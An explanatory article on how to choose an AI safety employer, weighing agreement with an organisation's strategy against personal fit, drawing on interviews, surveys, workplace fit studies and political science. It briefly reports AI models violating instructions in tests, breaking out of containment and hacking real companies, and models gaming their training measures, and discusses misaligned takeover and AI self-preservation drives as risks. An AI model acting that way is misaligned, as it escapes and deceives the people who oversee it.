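# Choosing an AI safety employer: agreement with an organisation's strategy and personal fit

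## The organisations and the disagreements between them

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about terrorists using AI and power becoming concentrated in a few hands, among other harms. The worry that has shaped the field most is loss of control, in which an AI system more capable than its makers acquires goals they did not intend and nobody can stop it. "Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

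AI safety employers disagree about how to reduce the risks from AI. Some build the most capable AI systems because they think careful people should lead the field, while others want governments to stop this development. A candidate therefore has to judge an organisation's strategy (its chosen route to its goal and the beliefs that route depends on) as well as their own personal fit, meaning how well they can expect to do the job compared with others who might do it. People in the field also speak of a theory of change, which is the chain of causes by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants.

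### Six kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable general AI models. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its theory of change is that a cautious company with models as strong as anyone's can do safety research that outsiders cannot, and can set practices that its rivals copy. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers some evidence of copying. It cites Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which ties safety measures to what a model can do. The policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar documents within about a year.

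METR, an independent research group, tests what new models can do, so that warnings can come from people with no model to sell. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing inside government, where the results can directly inform policy. Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study rules and institutions in advance because they expect officials to need detailed proposals once they decide to act. The campaign group PauseAI tries to win public support, so that voters press their governments to halt the development of more powerful systems. Funders such as Coefficient Giving pay for work that neither customers nor states would buy, and so influence which of the other theories of change are tried.

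Some organisations are of more than one kind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, started the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build its own AI systems, using a design he expects to be safe. Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that LawZero has no shareholders and has commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. This makes it a builder, a research group and a publicly funded project. Funding and personal ties also link organisations of different kinds. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and is married to Anthropic's president. A candidate who takes advice from several organisations may therefore be hearing fewer independent opinions than it seems.

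### What the specialists disagree about

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) examined whether people who work on AI safety share a plan, and found more disagreement than he had expected. He held 17 semi-structured interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and which mistakes people in the field had made. He defined human-level AI as a system that does roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person.

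| Claim | Respondents in favour | Respondents against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's large language models | 7 | 4 |
| Once AI can do AI research, progress will become extremely fast (a "hard takeoff") | 4 | 1 |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI is a credible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important means of prevention | 7 | 2 unenthusiastic |
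| The world should slow AI development in some way | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a good idea | 1 | 3 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 | 1, about OpenAI only |

These counts include only people who brought a view up. If five respondents regretted the three companies, the other twelve did not necessarily approve of them, since the subject may never have come up. McLean chose people for variety, for seniority and because he could reach them, and all of them already took the risk seriously to some extent. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was available, which is a gap because MIRI holds one of the most pessimistic positions in the field and several respondents criticised it. The table is best read as a record of what insiders disagreed about in 2023. Four of these disagreements are directly relevant to where a person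 should work.

Organisations disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive. If it is coming soon, there is more reason to choose a job whose results can take effect within a year or two, such as testing the next model or drafting emergency rules. A longer wait favours basic science and the slow building of institutions. Leaders of the AI companies now talk about it arriving within a few years. One of Anthropic's co-founders thinks that AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as early as 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). These leaders have a commercial interest in the claim, but they also see unreleased models that their critics do not.

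**How hard it is to make such AI safe.** *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on this question, and cites Anthropic's admission that the difficulty could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Aaron Scher of MIRI, in an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), said that building superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of AI takeover is overblown and worries more about central control of AI.

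A job-seeker who agrees with Scher has little reason to think that a company's safety team will finish its work before the company finishes the model, while one who places the problem near the easy end of the range may think that competent people in the right posts will be enough.

One of McLean's respondents, Alex Turner, doubted the takeover story because language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean by a request. That argument is weaker now, because models have since violated their instructions during tests and in some cases broken out of containment and hacked into real companies, as TVW recounts. Turner may still be right that the models understand what people want, but a system can understand an instruction without following it. Some people inside the companies are now worried too. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no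 lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

People disagree about whether taking part in the AI race gives a company useful influence. Supporters argue that a responsible company at the front can test for dangers in its own systems, warn others credibly, share safety techniques, and lobby knowledgeably for good rules. 80,000 Hours lists these possibilities but adds that a company must keep developing powerful AI to have them, and it calls this balance difficult. Daniel Filan had the opposing intuition. He told McLean that if people alarmed about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one would suspect that something had gone wrong. Holly Elmore, who favours winning over the public, thinks that clever schemes to steer AI from inside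 a few companies usually go wrong somewhere, and that an informed public is a more reliable source of safety.

Events in 2026 support both sides. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace at the frontier and promised outside evaluators access close to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI backed the general direction, according to *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?"; 吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This looks like the influence that Anthropic's theory of change predicts. But competition still works against caution. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks over the hacking ability of its model Astra, then released Astra even though its testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's safety framework also allows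 the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. On this evidence, a leading company can change what its rivals promise and how they test, but it is much less clear whether it can change how fast they move.

People in the field disagree about whether to put effort into safety research or into slowing development. Ben Cottier told McLean that buying time was worthwhile because people would need to try many alignment methods, and he was not optimistic about finding a good one quickly. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models, progress might come in a dangerous rush once the pause ended, and some development would move to places with looser rules.

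Slowing down has since gained powerful supporters. In July 2026 a group of AI researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the frontier, in a letter that Fortune (2026) described as careful and slightly vague. Amodei's essay followed. 吕 lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta, LeCun and President Trump among the opponents. Some critics suspect that strict standards would protect the companies that already have the money and computing power to meet them, and others fear that America would lose its lead. 吕 expects the argument to move from whether safety matters to who writes the standards and who has the power to pause.

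In 2023, a candidate who wanted a slowdown could tell employers apart by their public positions. That is harder now, because the head of a frontier company and a campaigner outside its offices may both say that AI is moving too fast. They disagree about what the company should do while nobody has slowed AI development down.

### Surveys since the interviews

Newer surveys cover more people than McLean did, but they focus more on risk than on strategy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people in AI research and engineering and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw future AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, wanted it soon, and knew little of the safety literature. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, including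 self-preservation, and wanted more caution. Respondents also rated, on a five-point scale, whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 (close to strong disagreement) and industry staff 3.57. Safety researchers were also more inclined than academics to believe that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon".

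The safety group was tiny, probably seven people, judging by its nine published averages, which are all multiples of one-seventh. The response rate was also only 10%. The two clusters are still a useful description of which beliefs tend to occur together, but the gap between professions is only weak evidence of a real difference.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Misalignment was among the more disputed risks because there is no historical record from which to estimate it. The study did not assess how well any remedy would work, which is the question on which employers' strategies differ.

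There is more agreement about research itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that its contributors largely agreed on what needs studying, though not on how to rank it. It also warns that better tools alone do little to get good practice adopted, noting that some prominent incidents of the past year involved failures that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate. A technical researcher could therefore move between several kinds of employer and keep much the same research agenda, even though those employers differ greatly in how they expect the research to matter.

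The companies' own staff also disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the problem can be fixed and others want training halted. In the same article, Anthropic said it may slow or hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A reporter's sources are not a representative sample, so the size of each camp is unknown, but a new employee might join a team that contains both.

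### Safety roles and capabilities work

Jobs within a frontier company also differ widely. A safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI. 80,000 Hours includes research on alignment and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), some governance research, designing rules for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by training larger models or improving their design. Most jobs at these companies are neither safety roles nor laboratory research. Recruiters and salespeople don't train models, but 80,000 Hours judges that such jobs mostly help the company succeed and so speed up AI development too.

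Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made the models far more useful and has arguably sped up the whole field. Ajeya Cotra suggested to McLean that work is harmful if it adds raw power without adding understanding or control, and worth doing if it contributes hugely to understanding or control, even if it brings some acceleration. This test helps with the clear cases, but the people who apply it have to estimate both effects, and they will tend to judge their own projects favourably.

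What a job title implies about the work also changes quickly. In its last substantial revision, in August 2024, the 80,000 Hours guide rated work done after a model's main training as less likely to hasten very powerful AI than building larger models. By September 2026, 吕 reports, OpenAI was promising full safety plans before it began reinforcement-learning experiments that might greatly raise a model's abilities. Such experiments normally come after the main training, so a candidate who relied on the 2024 rating could misjudge what a job is for.

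In most fields, an employee can disagree with the firm's strategy without much at stake. A manager who wanted to expand into Asia can still do honest work on the European plan. At a frontier AI company, an employee may believe that the product could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and that their own work would have contributed to it. Safer models are also easier to sell, so a safety role makes that contribution harder to assess but does not remove the worry. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, describing an atmosphere close to resignation. Coxon said people had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it safe, even if they saw a decent chance that it would spiral out of control.

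Refusing to work at a frontier company also carries a risk. If the optimists are right about what a careful company can do, every capable person who refuses to join one weakens it and leaves the decisions to people who worry less about safety. Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, but acknowledges that they have far more information and resources there than the public has. People with the same values can make opposite choices because they disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how much a company's own staff can change.

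## Fit with the work and fit with the organisation's aims

### Personal fit

People often use the word "fit" both for being good at a job and for believing in the employer. "Personal fit" covers only the first. In 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of its career guide, it means how well someone expects to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. EA Forum's *Personal fit*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, defines it as the person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. These definitions can give different answers, because an engineer may be better than most engineers but worse than the person a famous company would hire if she turned the job down.

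80,000 Hours estimates a person's expected impact by multiplying the average impact of the job by their personal fit. Suppose a typical hire does 10 units of good in a policy job and 6 in a job testing AI models. Someone with a fit of 0.5 for policy and 2 for testing would expect to do 5 units of good in policy and 12 in testing, so she should choose testing even though a typical hire does more good in policy.

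According to the EA Forum entry, when people can coordinate, a career with lower personal fit may do more for the community as a whole. Suppose research and operations matter equally, and Ana has a fit of 2 for research and 1.5 for operations, while Ben has 1.8 and 0.5. If Ana does the research and Ben the operations, their fits add up to 2.5. If they swap, the total is 3.3, although Ana is then in the job that suits her less.

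80,000 Hours gives fit so much weight because performance varies so widely. It cites a study of leaders in a range of fields in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Some of that gap is luck, since two equally able researchers can pick equally promising questions and one question can turn out to be much easier. In an older article, *Personal fit*, 80,000 Hours wrote that fit is often the most important factor in a career's impact once a person has identified some promising paths. Holden Karnofsky took a similar view in an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025). He doubted that people usually know enough about which cause or path is best for that knowledge to outweigh how good they will be at the work, though he allowed that the two considerations are often close.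 He also said that such views are hard to justify empirically, and that his came mostly from looking at how people he admired got where they were.

Both claims compare options that are all worth doing. Choosing between AI safety employers is harder because a candidate may think one of the options does harm. In that case the job's average impact is negative, and multiplying it by a high personal fit makes the result worse.

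Personal fit is also hard to predict. The career guide reports a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) of the tests that employers use to select staff. Structured interviews predicted later performance best, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for short samples of the actual work, 0.24 for tests that match people to jobs by their interests, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, the method closest to trusting one's gut.

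A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict the other (strictly, not with a straight line). A correlation is easier to interpret when converted into the share of people in the top half on one measure who are also in the top half on the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, that share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. It is about 64% for structured interviews and about 56% for unstructured ones, compared with 50% by chance.

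80,000 Hours advises people to test their fit in small steps before committing to anything. It suggests starting with a few hours of reading, then talking to people in the field, then doing a project of one to four weeks, and only then taking an internship or a degree. It also says the best predictor of job satisfaction is how engaging the work is from hour to hour. Fit also depends partly on where someone works. When rival firms hired away star investment analysts, the analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings, which suggests they owed some of their success to their old team.

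### Fit with the job and fit with the organisation

The workplace psychology paper *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) describes person–job fit as the match between a person and the tasks of a job. This includes whether the person has the abilities the job demands and whether the job supplies what the person needs or enjoys. A job can fit someone in one of these ways but not the other, as when a gifted programmer is bored by programming.

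Person–organisation fit is the match between a person and the organisation as a whole. Early researchers looked for similar personalities. Chatman (1989) shifted the focus to values, and shared values became the standard measure, though a few researchers have compared goals instead. Muchinsky and Monahan (1987) proposed that a person can fit either by resembling the organisation or by bringing skills it lacks. Kristof (1996) widened the second kind of fit to include an organisation that supplies what the person needs. Cable and DeRue (2002) proposed a model with three parts: shared values, a job that meets the person's needs, and a person who meets the job's demands. They found that different kinds of fit relate differently to how people feel and behave at work.

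Day-to-day fit is the match between a person and a job's tasks, manager, colleagues and conditions. Its main component is person–job fit, but it also includes what Kristof-Brown and colleagues call person–group and person–supervisor fit. Fit with aims is the match between a person's values and beliefs and those the organisation acts on. The closest research term is person–organisation fit, although it leaves out most of the beliefs.

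Neel Nanda's early career shows that a person can believe in the aims of AI safety work without much enjoying the work itself. Nanda, who now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had spent a year doing internships at three AI safety labs. He became much more convinced that the risks were real and that he could do useful work on them, but he did not greatly enjoy any of the internships. He then joined Anthropic's interpretability team and fell in love with the subject. He doubted that he could do a job he disliked every day, however good it was for the world.

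### What the workplace studies found

Kristof-Brown and colleagues pooled 172 studies containing 836 results. The table gives the average correlations for employees already in their jobs, corrected for imprecise questionnaires.

| Kind of fit | Job satisfaction | Commitment to the organisation | Intention to quit | Overall performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person–job | 0.56 | 0.47 | −0.46 | 0.20 |
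| Person–organisation | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.35 | 0.07 |
| Person–group | 0.31 | 0.19 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| Person–supervisor | 0.44 | 0.09 | not reported | 0.18 |

People who fit their job tend to like it. By the formula above, someone in the top half for person–job fit has about a 69% chance of being in the top half for satisfaction. Fit with the organisation is most closely associated with commitment to it. Both kinds of fit are more weakly related to performance. Someone in the top half for person–organisation fit has only about a 52% chance of being in the top half for performance. For person–job fit the chance is 56%, and the relationship varied so much between settings that there may be none in some of them.

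One very large study lowers the correlations for person–organisation fit. Vancouver and Schmitt (1991) compared the goals of 13,388 secondary school teachers with those of their principals and colleagues, and found unusually weak relationships. Without that study, the correlations are 0.50 with satisfaction, 0.65 with commitment and −0.47 with intention to quit, about as strong as for person–job fit. The table therefore doesn't establish that the job matters clearly more than the organisation when people think about leaving. Correlations with actually leaving were weak for both kinds of fit (−0.08 for the job, −0.14 for the organisation). Kristof-Brown and colleagues suggest that an employee who fits the job badly can retrain or move to another post in the same organisation, while one who fits the organisation badly eventually leaves.

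Much of the strength of these results depends on who answered the questions. Researchers can ask employees directly how well they fit ("perceived" fit). They can also ask them to describe themselves and the organisation separately, then compare the answers ("subjective" fit). Or they can compare employees' descriptions of themselves with somebody else's description of the organisation ("objective" fit). For person–organisation fit, the correlations are highest for perceived fit, lower for subjective fit and lowest for objective fit.

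| Measure of person–organisation fit | Job satisfaction | Commitment | Intention to quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived | 0.56 | 0.77 | −0.52 |
| Subjective | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.32 |
| Objective | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.19 |

An employee who is happy at work will tend to say that she fits in, and one who has decided to stay has a reason to see the place favourably. When the same person reports both the fit and its supposed result, her mood affects both answers and raises the correlation. This is clearest for contextual performance, which means helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. Its correlation with person–organisation fit was 0.45 when one person rated everything, and 0.06 when different people described the employee, the organisation and the performance. The popular idea that people who believe in an organisation's aims make more helpful colleagues therefore has very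 little support when the ratings come from different people.

Kristof-Brown and colleagues still see some value in self-reports. They point to a long-standing argument that people can only respond to their surroundings as they perceive them, so perceived fit may be the right thing to measure for predicting how someone will feel. That seems fair for satisfaction, but perceived fit doesn't help a candidate judge whether the organisation's plan is any good.

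Self-reported ratings of different kinds of fit are also strongly correlated. When people rated their fit directly, fit with the job and fit with the organisation correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.24 on objective measures. Someone who enjoys the work and likes the team may therefore sincerely report that she also agrees with the organisation. This is a good reason for someone trying to judge an AI company's strategy to write down what she thinks of it before she starts work.

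Applicants are in a worse position than employees to judge fit. Applicants' attraction to an organisation correlated at 0.62 with fit when researchers asked about fit directly, but at 0.22 when they calculated it from separate descriptions of the person and the organisation. For recruiters' decisions to offer a job, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.03. Kristof-Brown and colleagues conclude that impressions formed during recruitment "have little, if any, connection with reality", because they come from publicity material and short interviews. They also cite some evidence that recruiters who sense a good fit are mostly noticing that the applicant resembles them. A candidate who feels that her interviewers are her kind of people has therefore learned little about the organisation beyond the interviewers themselves.

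Another 25 studies treated what the person wanted and what the organisation offered separately instead of merging them into one score. Most found that people were much less content when the organisation provided less of something than they wanted, but hardly minded when it provided more. If that pattern holds for caution about AI, which none of these studies looked at, a worried researcher at a company she finds careless will be unhappier than a relaxed researcher at a very cautious nonprofit. Fit also seems to matter more on questions that are important to the person. The averages come from ordinary workforces, so they may understate how much a mismatch affects people who chose their career because of AI risk.

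### An experiment with rival campaigns

All these studies are limited because people choose their employers. People who detest an organisation's purpose seldom apply to work there, and those who are hired seldom stay. Surveys of existing staff therefore include few severe mismatches, which might partly explain why person–organisation fit seems only weakly related to performance. Measuring the effect of a severe mismatch requires assigning people to organisations at random.

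Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, did this during the 2012 American presidential election. They chose an election because each campaign had a well-known mission with real opponents, whereas nobody, they remark, would have disagreed with the mission of a cancer charity. They surveyed students about which party they favoured and how strongly. About two weeks later they began bringing students into a laboratory, where everyone stuffed fundraising letters for their college so that the researchers could measure how fast each person worked. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work for Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's, preparing letters to independent voters in Ohio, a swing state. Some received only a fixed wage, and others also received $0.50 or $1.00 for each letter they completed.

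Students working for the side they favoured produced 72% more letters than those working for the other side. Part of the difference came from people who chose not to work at all, and part from how hard the rest worked. Compared with students who did not feel strongly about the candidates, matched workers produced about a quarter more (the paper gives both 23% and 27%) and mismatched workers produced 43% less, so mismatch had the larger effect.

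Payment per letter raised output by 13% among matched workers and by 86% among mismatched ones, and it made up more than two-thirds of the output lost to the mismatch. The published version, *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016), also concludes that a match motivates strongly and that performance pay works mostly on people who lack one.

Their model shows why pay should have such an uneven effect. A worker chooses a level of effort $e$ to maximise

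$$U(e) = (w + pe) + \theta M(e,\gamma) - C(e).$$

Here $w$ is the fixed wage, $p$ the payment per letter and $C$ the cost of effort, which rises faster and faster as the worker does more. $M$ is the satisfaction of working for a cause, and it depends on how strongly the worker cares, $\gamma$. The sign $\theta$ is 1 if the worker supports the employer's mission and −1 if she opposes it, so for an opponent every letter is distasteful as well as tiring. At the best level of effort, the gain from one more letter equals its cost: $p + \theta M_e = C_e$, where the subscript means the change caused by a little more effort. Differentiating again gives the response of effort to pay:

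$$\frac{de}{dp} = \frac{1}{C_{ee} - \theta M_{ee}}.$$

$M_{ee}$ is negative because the hundredth letter for a good cause is less satisfying than the first. This makes the denominator larger for a supporter, so extra pay has less effect on how many letters she writes. For an opponent, each further letter adds less distaste than the one before, which makes the denominator smaller and the effect of extra pay larger.

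The fixed wage $w$ does not appear in either condition, so in this model a higher salary can persuade a doubter to take the job but cannot make her work harder once she has it. Pay at frontier AI companies is mostly fixed in this sense. 80,000 Hours describes it as high and structured to reward staying, at least for the first few years. Carpenter and Gong's experiment paid people per letter, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for alignment researchers. The more encouraging half of their result, that money can replace most of the missing motivation, therefore probably does not apply well to AI safety.

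Other features of the experiment limit what a job-seeker can learn from it. The students did simple clerical work for a short time, for a campaign they had not chosen to join. They did not have months to get used to the place, make friends or be persuaded. Earlier experiments, in which participants' work earned money for a charity, mostly found smaller effects, perhaps because nobody was working for a cause they opposed. Still, random assignment shows that the mismatch itself reduced the work. It rules out the possibility, which weakens the surveys, that contented people merely report a better fit.

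### Shared values and disputed beliefs

Neither the surveys nor the experiment measured disagreement about how to reach a shared goal, which is the most common kind between AI safety staff and their employers. Someone who objects to a frontier AI company's strategy usually shares the company's stated goal, that advanced AI arrive without a catastrophe, but disagrees about what will achieve it. She might match the company almost perfectly on a values questionnaire. By contrast, a voter who opposes a candidate usually disagrees about ends as well as means.

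Researchers have hardly studied agreement about strategy on its own. When Kristof-Brown and colleagues sorted studies of fit by what they compared, they mentioned strategy only as an example of the category "other", and they gave no separate result for that category. Shared values had a correlation of 0.51 with job satisfaction, shared goals 0.31 and similar personality 0.08. The figure for goals comes from three studies, and teachers make up more than 90% of their participants.

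The teacher study is nonetheless the closest thing to a test of the AI safety case. The researchers asked teachers how important each of 14 goals was for the school, rather than to them personally. Kristof-Brown and colleagues mention this as a possible flaw, because it may have measured agreement more than fit. But an AI safety candidate is asking roughly about agreement on what the organisation ought to pursue. The weak results could mean that employees tolerate disagreement about goals more easily than a clash of values. They could also reflect the measure, which relied on other people's reports of the school's goals, or something particular to teachers, since another study of secondary schools also found below-average effects. The stakes are also lower in a school, where the wrong priorities are unlikely to cause deaths.

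There are arguments that a dispute about strategy would be milder than the mismatches in this research, and others that it would be worse. Kristof-Brown and colleagues draw on older theories in social psychology that people need others to confirm their view of the world, and that similar colleagues meet this need. An employee who disagrees with the strategy but shares her colleagues' fears about AI gets much of that confirmation. She can talk to them about what worries her most, which she could not do in most workplaces. Person–organisation fit also correlated at 0.43 with trust in one's manager. If shared values explain this, people who disagree about means may still trust each other's motives.

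In Carpenter and Gong's model, however, what matters is whether the worker thinks her effort helps or harms the cause she cares about. An employee who believes that her company's participation in the AI race makes catastrophe more likely is in much the same position as a Democrat addressing envelopes for Romney, even if she admires her colleagues' values. Someone who thinks the strategy is merely useless is closer to the students who did not care much either way. The model also implies that a mismatch most affects those who care most, a group that includes many people in AI safety.

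The conflict between these arguments may be smaller than it seems, because a person can disagree with an organisation's strategy and still think her own task is worth doing. For example, a security engineer can believe that her company should never have built its models and still think it worthwhile to protect them from theft. Her effort would then count as a match in Carpenter and Gong's sense, even though her opinion of the company would not. No study has tested this, but someone choosing an employer could ask separately whether she shares the organisation's values, whether she believes in its plan, and whether her own work would still be useful if the plan were wrong.

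### Working among people one disagrees with

Two people with the same objections to an employer can have very different experiences there, because some people work better than others with colleagues who think they are mistaken. 80,000 Hours asked Nanda whether safety-minded researchers should consider companies with less interest in safety. He thought that some could have a large effect at such companies and that many would have little. In his view, those likely to succeed have experience of getting things done inside organisations, notice opportunities or create them without waiting for permission, are comfortable working with people they disagree with on important matters, and think independently.

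By "comfortable" he meant more than able to endure the job. He said someone who grits their teeth on the way to work every day is more likely to burn out and will be a worse diplomat. He recommended treating it more like a job with colleagues whose views one can leave aside. It helps that people with opposed opinions often want the same work done. His example was monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to catch it gaming the measures used to train it. Both a colleague who only wants a better product and someone worried about losing control of AI have reason to support that.

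Comfort and independence are both on Nanda's list, but they can conflict, because the easiest way to become comfortable among people one disagrees with is to stop disagreeing, or to stop thinking about the disagreement. 80,000 Hours seems to have this danger in mind. Its guide to frontier AI companies recommends working at them more to people who keep questioning the effect of their own work, are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and are financially and psychologically ready to leave. So a candidate who has always got on well with everyone should also ask whether she has ever held an unpopular opinion at work for a year or more and, if she gave it up, whether an argument persuaded her or she got tired of holding it.

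Tolerance of disagreement is part of fit because it depends on the workplace as well as the person. In the meta-analysis, fit with one's supervisor correlated at only 0.46 with fit with the organisation, and Kristof-Brown and colleagues infer that employees do not see their boss as representing the whole organisation. Someone can reject the chief executive's strategy and work for a manager who rejects it too. A dissenter whose teammates share her doubts needs much less independence than the only worried person in a product group. Talking to the team can show a candidate which situation she would be in, and is easier than predicting her own resilience.

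Nanda's list is the judgement of one manager at a frontier AI company, and nobody has tested whether people with these traits do better. His account of himself gives the list some credibility. He says he can keep a view very different from that of the people around him only with active effort. He advised anyone who is no better at this than he is to avoid the less safety-minded companies, and he works at a company that his interviewer described as already quite focused on safety.

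## Partial and foundational disagreement

One person who disagrees with Anthropic may think it should publish more of its safety research, while another may think it should close. Whether either of them should work there depends on what they disagree about and on what the job is.

### The layers of a strategy

A strategy has several layers, and a person can accept some and reject others. Goals and values are what the organisation wants to bring about, and for whom. Its beliefs about the world include how soon very capable AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, and what rivals and governments will do. The theory of change is its account of how its work will achieve those goals. Tactics are the means it chooses when several would fit that theory, such as lobbying officials in private or campaigning in public. Conduct includes whether it keeps its promises, is honest about its products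 and lets former staff criticise it.

Anthropic's goal is for the world to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The usual case for the company starts from the belief that others will build such AI whether or not Anthropic does. Anthropic's theory of change is that having a careful company among the leading developers makes the race safer, and its responsible scaling policy is one of its tactics.

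The layers depend loosely on one another. Someone who thinks that rivals would slow down if Anthropic stopped also has a reason to doubt the theory of change, because much of the case for staying in the race assumes that rivals wouldn't. Someone who thinks the responsible scaling policy is badly drafted can accept everything else. A person can also accept a tactic and reject the views behind it. For example, a campaigner who wants every frontier company closed may still prefer a company with a responsible scaling policy to one without.

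### What political coalitions can live with

Political scientists have used similar layers for decades. In the 1980s Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy disputes that last ten years or more, such as those over water or air pollution. An advocacy coalition is a group of officials, legislators, lobbyists, researchers and others who hold similar beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their actions. Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort these beliefs into three levels in their 2007 chapter in *Theories of the Policy Process*.

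Deep core beliefs are very general beliefs about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, and the proper role of government. People acquire most of them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area and cover whose welfare counts, how serious the problem is and what causes it. They are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs (also called secondary aspects) concern narrower matters, such as the rules of one programme or conditions in one place. People revise these more readily because doing so takes less evidence and fewer people have to agree.

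| Layer of a strategy | Example of a disagreement | Nearest level in Sabatier's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals and values | How much the interests of future generations count | Deep core, partly policy core |
| Beliefs about the world | Whether current methods can make very capable AI safe | Policy core |
| Theory of change | Whether a company in the race can make the race safer | Policy core |
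| Tactics | Whether to publish a particular test result | Secondary |
| Conduct | Whether the leaders misled their staff | None |

The match is rough because Sabatier's levels describe how general a belief is and how stubbornly people hold it, and neither determines whether a job is worth doing.

Sabatier's examples are more directly useful, because they show people cooperating across some differences and not others. In the Lake Tahoe basin, the main conflict was over whether to develop the land or preserve it, but the two sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe. In California, recreational and commercial fishers united against marine protected areas, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem, and this split their coalition into two looser groups. Sabatier suggests that the "stickiest glue" in a coalition may be a shared position on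 a question that covers the whole policy area, matters a great deal to the people involved and has long divided them. In AI safety, whether the world should stop building more powerful systems fits that description well.

Sabatier also thinks that opponents can negotiate about facts more easily than about values. They have almost no prospect of changing each other's minds in a dispute that is mostly about values, such as abortion, but researchers from both sides can at least partly settle how serious a problem is and what causes it. Many disputes between AI safety employers are factual in this sense. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, once considered whether he would pause if he ran an AI company whose system might be able to take over the world and might want to. Speaking only for himself, he said it would depend on what the pause would accomplish, since it might alarm the world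 into regulating, or rivals might laugh and carry on. Someone who wants the company to stop today may disagree with him only about that prediction. But the disputed facts concern systems that nobody has built and political events with no close precedent, so research may not settle them in time to help a candidate decide.

Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*, tested which shared beliefs are associated with collaboration. They surveyed 753 organisations involved in national climate policy in 11 countries. Each organisation named its long-term collaborators and rated its agreement with 30 to 67 statements, depending on the country. The researchers defined the ten statements with the most varied answers in each country as divisive beliefs.

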